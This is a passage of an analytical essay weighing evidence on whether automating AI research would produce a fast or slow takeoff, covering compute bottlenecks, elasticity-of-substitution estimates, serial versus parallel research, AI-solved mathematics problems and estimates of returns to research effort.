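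A diary can separate these activities better than a survey. Brauer (2021), in *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies*, analysed 559 tasks that eight students and postdoctoral researchers had logged under headings such as coding, reading and writing. But the participants recorded only active working hours, not the days they might spend waiting for a program to run, so even a perfect diary of this kind would overstate the share of project time spent thinking. Eight volunteers are also far too few to represent scientists in general.

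The pandemic offers more useful evidence, because it closed laboratories while leaving scientists able to think. In spring 2020, 91 per cent of the scientists in the pandemic survey reported that their institution had closed to non-essential staff. Research suffered more than teaching, fundraising or other work. Laboratory fields such as biochemistry and chemistry lost the most research time, while mathematics, statistics and economics were among the fields that lost the least. Yet 21 per cent of the scientists spent more time on research than before. Many parents also had children at home, so the lost hours only partly reflect how much science depends on laboratories. They also cover only a few weeks, when many people could catch up on analysis and writing. A chemist kept out of the laboratory for longer would eventually run out of such work.

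There is even less evidence for AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides their work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It recommends that companies track how much time staff spend on each activity, but someone would first have to build the software and address employees' privacy concerns. None of these studies measures the share in Amdahl's law, which would be well worth measuring for AI research.

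### Fields that wait

Case histories give a rough idea of how much fields differ in the share of research time spent thinking. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after eleven months of testing and manufacturing. If the researchers had been able to think instantly, they would have saved two days on the design and perhaps a little more on planning the trials.

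Waiting time can also be shortened. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but in 2020 companies sped up the process by overlapping stages of testing that normally follow one another and by starting production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments had agreed to cover the cost if they didn't. Most of the speedup came from money and organisation, which faster thinkers could also use if they could persuade people to pay and regulators to agree.

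Progress in particle physics depends on construction. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN found it in 2012 with an accelerator 27 kilometres around. A brilliant AI in 1964 might have designed the accelerator much sooner, but people would still have had to dig the tunnel and make thousands of superconducting magnets. Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time.

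AI research falls somewhere between fields limited by human thinking and fields limited by physical experiments. It needs no cell cultures or tunnels, but training a leading model can take months. If somebody showed that human thinking accounts for 90 per cent of the time AI projects take, that result might be twice as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a slow takeoff. The ratio would hardly be higher, because even instant thinking would speed up such projects at most tenfold, which also fits the slow takeoff that Christiano describes.

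### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians need almost no equipment and run no clinical trials, so if thinking is the main bottleneck in any field, it should be in mathematics. A sudden increase in the supply of thinking should then produce a sudden increase in results. AI suddenly increased that supply in 2026, which makes mathematics the nearest thing to a natural experiment on this question.

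djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the six months before the count in early December, by AI or by people working with it. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. One of the 2026 results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained it on 20 November with internal Claude models.

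Counting mentions is a reasonable way to rank problems because it doesn't depend on one person's taste. But it favours old, easily stated problems in large fields, and a deep question in a small field may get few mentions. It could also make earlier decades look less productive than they were, because a problem solved in the 1990s had less time to attract attention while it was open. Neither bias seems nearly large enough to explain the difference between 32 problems solved in six months, a rate of 64 a year, and the rate of less than one a year from 1992 to 2025.

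Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share matters because a computer may find a counterexample to a claim about all whole numbers just by trying a great many of them, while a proof has to cover every case. If most of the AI results had been counterexamples, they would have been better evidence of fast searching than of thinking.

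*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports almost the same proportion for OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples. The two figures aren't fully independent, since some problems are counted in both. Leech and colleagues also report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if the failures took as long as the successes, the model used about 32 hours of computing for each problem it solved.

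The groundwork for solving hundreds of these problems already existed, but nobody had found the way from there to the answer. Before these results, someone could have argued that famous problems had to wait for the rest of mathematics to mature, and that no amount of thought in a single afternoon would speed this up. That may still be true of some of the more than 90 per cent of OpenAI's problems that were not solved, since they may need theories that mathematicians or machines have to build one on top of another.

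We can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from speed, because the models also worked on many problems at once and were better than people at finding some of the proofs. A mathematician who thought ten times as fast might still never have found those proofs.

We can learn even less from them about experimental science, where nobody can confirm a result by reasoning alone. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected some uses to follow once mathematicians had understood the new ideas, unless people left that understanding to AI as well. So even in mathematics, there may be a new delay between proving a theorem and people understanding it well enough to use it.

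The count therefore strongly supports the commenter's view that thinking is a bottleneck in mathematics, but it only weakly supports a fast takeoff. AI research includes some mathematics and a great deal of programming, where faster thinking should help in the same way, but it also requires experiments, which proofs do not. The evidence is perhaps 1.2 times as likely under a fast takeoff as under a slow one.

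### More thinkers or faster thinkers

Companies that automate research will get both more workers and faster ones. Serial speed is how fast one researcher, human or AI, completes steps that must be done in order. Increasing it can achieve things that adding researchers can't. Ten mathematicians can work on ten separate problems at once, but if they share one proof in which each step depends on the one before, nine of them may have little to do.

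*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some computations are inherently serial, including many in mathematical reasoning and in the simulation of physical systems, where each state depends on the previous one. Adding processors does little to speed them up. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) makes a similar point about crash programmes such as the Manhattan Project, which spend more money to finish sooner. The extra money saves a lot of time when researchers can try several approaches at once, as they could for enriching uranium, but much less when they have to solve the problems in order or when every test takes a long time.

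Economists usually allow for this with a single number. If S is the number of researchers, they assume that the rate of progress is proportional to

S^λ

where λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4. Ten times as many researchers then make progress 5.6 times as fast. Researchers who each did everything ten times as fast, experiments included, would make it ten times as fast.

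The difference becomes enormous with large numbers. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a company runs 330,000 AI researchers at 57 times human speed, so each gets through almost five years of thinking in a month. A team of 100 people would need about 16,000 years to match that month's work if λ were 1, with no penalty for numbers. They would need about 2,100 years if λ were 3/4, and about 270 if it were 1/2. These figures leave out the experiments. Even the lowest seems suspicious, because it implies that the AIs would make 270 years of progress in a month, though none of them could follow a line of thought for more than five years in that time.

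Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, makes this objection precise in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that the usual formula has diminishing returns but no upper limit, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any length of time. His counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

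Trammell therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and software for managing teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the limit on how much effort current technology can use at once. Better technology raises this limit, but developing it is also research.

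After AI takes over research, the pace of progress depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the limit never matters and the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without end, though less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

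New copies of an AI worker start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and records, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in how many can work together. But the copies also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Developers may eventually be able to make models whose thinking varies more than people's does. Delays from experiments are harder to reduce, because many experiments consist of computations that have to run one after another, and only faster chips or better methods can shorten those.

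Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a related conclusion by considering how long each round of self-improvement takes. Growth can keep speeding up while the rounds get shorter, but the speedup probably ends when they can't get any shorter.

Trammell's argument shows that a limit must exist at any given moment, but we don't know whether it is low enough to slow a takeoff. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start repeating each other's work. His accompanying paper also suggests studying past improvements to such a model. If most of them work equally well in any order, many researchers could have found them at once, but extra researchers would have helped much less if each improvement works only when added to earlier ones. Both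 studies look feasible now, and we would learn more about takeoff from either than from another survey of professors' working hours.

Some people rely on the reverse thought experiment, in which researchers become fewer or slower. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers working at a tenth of the speed, which makes a large gain from more or faster researchers easier to believe. With λ = 3/4, a tenth of the researchers would make progress at 18 per cent of the present rate. That is a dramatic slowdown, and it is hard to believe that AI researchers' work has no effect on the pace.

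Slowing people down has a much larger effect than speeding them up. If thinking takes half of a project's time, researchers who think ten times as slowly need 5.5 times as long to finish, while researchers who think ten times as fast make the project only 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking takes just 10 per cent of the time, slower thinking makes the project take almost twice as long, while faster thinking speeds it up by about 10 per cent. AI companies have also hired roughly as many people as they have computing power for. If they lost most of those people, chips would sit idle, but if they added ten times as many, most of them would be waiting for a chip.

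## Do experiments and computing power limit AI research?

A company that could run unlimited AI researchers would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Testing a new training method requires training one model with it and another without it, then comparing them. Each test occupies chips for hours, days or months, and many ideas fail. As the easy improvements run out, each new one also takes more tests to find. People who doubt that software alone can produce a fast takeoff therefore argue that even with unlimited AI researchers, the speed of experiments would limit AI progress.

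Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, rather than for training or running finished models. The argument over whether it limits AI research depends on how far better thinking can make up for a shortage.

### A ceiling on progress

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it gives

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

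Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is the amount of thinking, whether people or machines do it. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of computing power, and 1 − a is the importance of thinking. The last symbol, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other, and it is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

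If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input limits progress. Tom Davidson (2025) works through the case where ρ = −0.2 and the two weights are equal in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With computing power fixed, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking increases, so Y approaches 0.5^(1 ÷ −0.2) = 2^5 = 32. Even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would then speed up progress only about 30 times. The table shows the results for other values of ρ, with equal weights and no extra chips.

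| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

A ceiling of 32 wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff, since ten years of progress would take less than four months at that speed. But the speed of progress approaches the ceiling slowly as researchers are added. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, which at ρ = −0.2 makes progress 10 times as fast. These AI workers would also need chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves how best to divide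 the chips to future research.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. At ρ = −0.2, it drops from 32 to about 8 if computing power has a weight of two thirds, and rises to 243 if the weight is one third. An efficient company should divide its spending roughly in proportion to the weights. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If research budgets are similar, computing power has the larger weight and the ceiling is closer to 8.

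Researchers at Epoch AI used a study of American factories to put σ at about 0.7, which gives a ceiling of around 6. According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. It's hard to know how well any of these estimates apply to an AI laboratory.

### What four companies spent

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies themselves. They covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants to do, so that

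ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of computing. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, the company raises its computing per employee by σ per cent. For example, if relative wages rise tenfold and σ is 0.5, computing per employee rises only about threefold, and computing takes a smaller share of the budget than before. If σ is 2, it rises a hundredfold and takes a larger share.

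Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They priced computing at the rental rates of the chips each company probably had, adjusted for speed.

Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The two sources may define experiments differently. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, because the error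 only changes the constant in the equation, but it could distort the result if the true ratio changed over time.

The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58. On this estimate thinking replaces computing power easily and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because researchers working on larger models may need larger experiments. It replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

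E = x × K ÷ T

T is the computing power that goes into training, and x is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still be informative. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

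The conclusion reverses because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose each calculation becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest training run needs 1,000 times as many calculations. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size then costs 100 times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If the input is raw computing, they were buying more of it as its price fell, which suggests that it could replace staff. But if the input is large experiments, the same spending suggests that the companies couldn't do without them, because they were paying more for them as the price rose.

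The baseline has better data, since the second version relies more heavily on the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute. Fixing that ratio at a third means E can change only through x, so the number of large experiments the companies could run never changes. The argument for the second version is that adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing were the right input.

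The baseline estimate is also less robust than it looks. It stayed between about 1.5 and 2.8 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the results of their checks as similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, which would be around 300 with equal weights. The estimate from the second version stayed near or below zero in every check. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which is reasonable given that there are only 27 observations from four companies. The estimates are about as likely under a fast takeoff as under a slow one, so they shouldn't much change anyone's view of which to expect.

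### Getting round the limit

Davidson calls the compute argument the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating. But he thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, higher than most estimates from the wider economy. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of average. Their median guess was six times. These are only eight people's opinions, but they suggest that better thinking can speed up progress even with the same chips.

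A reader of Davidson's essay also pointed out that computing power for AI experiments had grown about 100 million times in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, adding more of one of them should have been nearly useless for part of that time. With the lower figure for researchers and ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that doubling the number of AI researchers at the start of the period would have sped up progress by less than 1 per cent. This is very hard to believe, and Davidson agreed that it counts against the simple formula.

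It counts for less if large experiments are the scarce input. Most of the extra computing power went into making models bigger, so the number of large experiments a company could run changed far less than its supply of chips. Davidson argues that the worldwide number has fallen, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If large experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a moderate limit, since each company could still have set aside enough chips for the tests it most needed.

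Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models. Davidson says this completely undermines the objection, which assumes that one input stays fixed. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the gain cancels out because the same improvement lets the company train a more capable leading model, and experiments near that new level need as much computing power as before. The company could avoid this by pausing work on a more capable leading model and using the computing power it saves on experiments, which would help if researchers could still learn what they needed from models below the frontier.

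Davidson also expects AI researchers to stop unpromising experiments early, find bugs before a run starts, and work on improvements that need little testing, such as better software around a finished model. Only one of these routes needs to work. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather unlikely. The AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They agreed that AI could get much more out of limited computing power, but guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty.

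Even if Davidson is right about ρ, the limit will matter eventually. Ten times as much thinking raises research output 2.8-fold if ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold if ρ = 0, which is a small difference. With 100,000 times as much thinking, the increases are 20-fold and 316-fold. Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

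### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Whether computing power limits AI research depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined where past software improvements came from. An earlier study had estimated that language models in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computing power than those in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach's team removed recent improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two each, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

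The team then trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older network design, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the team could reconstruct, counting every doubling equally.

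If most progress comes from improvements like these, a company with a fixed supply of chips would have trouble finding them and benefiting from them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement could even make small models worse and large ones better, in which case researchers would probably discard it.

Findings from small experiments can fail to hold for larger models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how developers should divide computing power between making models larger and training them on more data. Their rule worked well in the range they had tested, but it gave large models too little data. Other researchers corrected it in 2022.

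However, Gundlach's team could see the transformer's lead growing with size even though their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. Researchers can therefore look for improvements of this kind by testing an idea at several small sizes and measuring the trend. The factor of 350 is an extrapolation over a huge range, and nobody has checked it by training an LSTM on a 2023 budget. So the study weakens the case for relying on small experiments but doesn't show that they fail.

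### Training runs that take months

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. At that pace, if each generation of AI has to finish training before it can help build the next, a company can train at most four generations a year, however capable the models are.

More efficient training could shorten the wait. With software ten times as efficient, a company could train the same model in nine days. But a company that wanted a much better model would probably use the gain for a larger run and wait three months again. A company could also keep improving one model with extra training after the main run, which takes much less time than starting over. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. If somebody showed that a company could make several generations' worth of progress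 without a new full-length run, that would remove one of the better reasons to expect a takeoff lasting years.

### Experiments on the experimenters

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed experiments to test whether computing power limits AI research. One would give researchers computing budgets at random and compare how much each group discovers. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more chips to their best teams and most promising projects. Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that also varies the amount of labour. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI workers instead of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

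The survey would probably tell us little. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if σ is 1 and 1.47 times if σ is 2.58. No manager could guess that precisely, though if many answered "hardly at all", that would suggest σ is near zero. Even a trial with ten times the labour would barely distinguish a ceiling of 32 times the current speed from no ceiling. A trial with a thousand times the labour would distinguish them clearly, because progress would be about 10 times as fast with that ceiling and 32 times as fast without one. Only AI workers would make a trial that large affordable.

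Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of this kind. Several studies of AI agents come close, but none varies both inputs independently:

- *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents with more resources did only slightly better, and that their gains usually levelled off after about nine hours. After that they spent much of their computing power on retries and debugging, so the plateau may say more about those agents than about research.

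- In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs that compared the same agent and model. An agent may simply keep going when its search is going well, which is the problem that random budgets would solve.

- *MLS-Bench* (2026) let agents divide a fixed amount of computing among experiments of different sizes. They generally did worse than agents with a fixed schedule of full-sized runs, so at that point they couldn't use small experiments in the way Davidson expects.

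- METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the costs of labour, AI use and experiments on one scale for a contest to train a small language model quickly. Each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This helps with comparing people and machines, but doesn't show how well either could do with fewer chips.

TasteVal gave every attempt the same chip time, so it can't show how a larger or smaller budget would affect the results. *RSIGym* (2026) would make this easier to test, because it lets experimenters change an AI researcher's total budget while keeping everything else the same.

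If 1,000 times as much AI labour made progress 30 or more times as fast on the same chips, that would favour a fast takeoff by perhaps three to one. A speed-up of only two or three times would favour a slow one by about as much. Either result would need a second test, which Ho and Whitfill also proposed, to see whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. If most did, AI researchers could do much of their work with experiments on small models. If many failed or ranked differently in large ones, even a large speed-up in the first test might not carry over to leading models. The full second test requires training a model as large as the leading ones, so only a few companies could run it.

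## Does each software improvement pay for the next?

Suppose an AI company has automated all of its research and cannot get more chips. Its AI researchers find a way to run themselves on half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many of them. The larger workforce finds more improvements, which let the company run still more researchers. But the easy improvements tend to come first, so each new one takes more work than the last. If the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, progress speeds up and a software intelligence explosion follows; otherwise, progress slows down.

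### Where the threshold lies

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, which allows a second researcher to run. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles. If the number of papers needed instead grows by half each time, progress speeds up. The second doubling then takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Taken literally, this second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, so something must stop the process before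 then.

Researchers summarise the balance with a single number, the returns to research effort (r). It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. To double efficiency once, cumulative research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes that many times as much research as the one before. The workforce doing the research is twice as large, so each doubling takes

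2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 the factor is exactly 1 and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. At r = 1.5 each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before, and at r = 0.8 it takes about a fifth more. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next few go as follows.

| Doubling of efficiency | Days at r = 1.5 | Days at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
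| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 24 | 36 |
| Third | 19 | 42 |
| Fourth | 15 | 50 |
| Fifth | 12 | 60 |
| First ten together | 131 | 738 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes a little over four months in one case and two years in the other.

This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. A growth law from the economist Charles Jones drops that assumption:

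growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is the same allowance for duplicated work as before. Once AI does all the research, I grows in proportion to A, so A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β) and rises over time if λ is larger than β. Since r = λ ÷ β, the threshold is still r = 1, but each doubling now takes 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. For a given r, progress therefore speeds up or slows down more gradually when λ is below 1.

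In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden use 0.3 in place of λ, partly because researchers also need experiments. The first ten doublings then take 224 days at r = 1.5, where progress accelerates, and 383 days at r = 0.8, where it slows. Both figures assume that the first doubling takes one month. If it took six, ten doublings would take more than three and a half years even at r = 1.5. So whether r is above 1 doesn't by itself determine whether takeoff is fast. The speed of research at the moment of full automation matters at least as much.

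### Estimates from past research

We can estimate r before research is automated, because r also describes human researchers. To do so, we compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

Some of the best data come from chess, because programmers have improved the open-source engine Stockfish continuously and anyone can test old versions against new ones. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r at about 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Progress was uneven, with a jump in efficiency in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. For other fields, Eth and Davidson report central estimates from Epoch AI of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The range for image recognition,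 which they consider the most relevant of these fields, is 0.8 to 2.4.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates of r in 2025, using the number of published papers to measure research input. They got about 1.3 for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and 1.9 for language models (1.1 to 3.2). Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

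But the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress came from the chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If computing counts for two thirds of research input, the total grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which puts r just below 1. If the supply of chips stops growing while AI labour expands, only the remaining third of the input grows, which divides r by three. This correction lowers the estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

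This correction is too large if Davidson is right that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, so the disagreement over r is partly the same as the one over computing power.

Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this and several other differences between past research and an explosion with fixed hardware. They began with the figure for computer vision and adjusted it step by step.

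| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add: more efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Subtract: no growth in chips for experiments | 3 |
| Subtract: no larger scale of hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Subtract: easy improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson had earlier made similar corrections less formally, lowering their best guess from a range of 1–4 to 0.5–2 with hardware fixed. Each step is reasonable, but the sizes are mostly judgement. The first step doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The third cuts r by a quarter to account for the lack of new chips, while Ho and Whitfill would cut it by two thirds. Using Ho and Whitfill's correction and leaving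 everything else unchanged would make the table's final estimate about 0.5.

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would follow, using random values for r, the first speed-up from automation (between 2 and 32 times) and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In about 60 per cent of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years of progress did. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

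### What to count

Even without the problem of chips, both halves of the ratio are hard to measure. Language models use residual connections, which came from research on images, so counting only papers about language leaves out some of the work behind them. Counting one company's staff leaves out academics whose ideas it used, while counting everyone in computer science would include a lot of work unrelated to language models.

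The choice of measure greatly affects r, because a new field grows much faster than the larger field around it. Suppose software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of about 1.1. Research and engineering staff numbers across the whole sector have grown by only 23 per cent a year, which gives 4.4. If the measure includes computing for experiments, r is 0.8.

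The data often can't show which measure of research input is right. The best measure should do most to explain when software improved quickly and when it improved slowly, but Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no measure explained the record significantly better than assuming that research effort made no difference at all. That assumption is hard to believe, so the result mostly shows how little information the data contain.

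Output is hard to measure too. For most fields, researchers have only an average rate of improvement over several years, so they must assume constant progress. They usually measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI systems a company can put to work on research depends on the cost of running a model. New capabilities are also hard to count. Eth and Davidson treat a new capability as a doubling if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies of the model. That definition is sensible, but no one has a good way to measure whether a capability meets it.

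### Two conditions instead of one

The standard growth law also treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The law implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of GPT-2 wouldn't have made much difference to AI research.

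Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power, counting better work as well as more of it. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no computing power for its own tasks, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the pace of research. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

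Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

The factor 1 − σ appears because a shortage of human work matters less if other work can partly replace it. All growth rates are continuous, so a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year has a rate of 0.92.

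For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates into that rate of 0.92. Research staff at leading companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so the returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52), just above the 1 needed for each efficiency improvement to sustain the next.

Estimating capability takes more guesswork because there is no list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli inferred it from the length of tasks AI can complete, counting only the growth that came from software. Converting task length into the share of research work that AI can automate also requires knowing how much of that work consists of long tasks. In the main estimate, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60 per cent of the work still done by people. That gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

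The 60 per cent figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. That is still above the threshold, so efficiency looks like the more likely obstacle. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

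Those simulations drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. Capability and efficiency were both high enough in 49 per cent of the draws, only capability in 37 per cent, only efficiency in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent.

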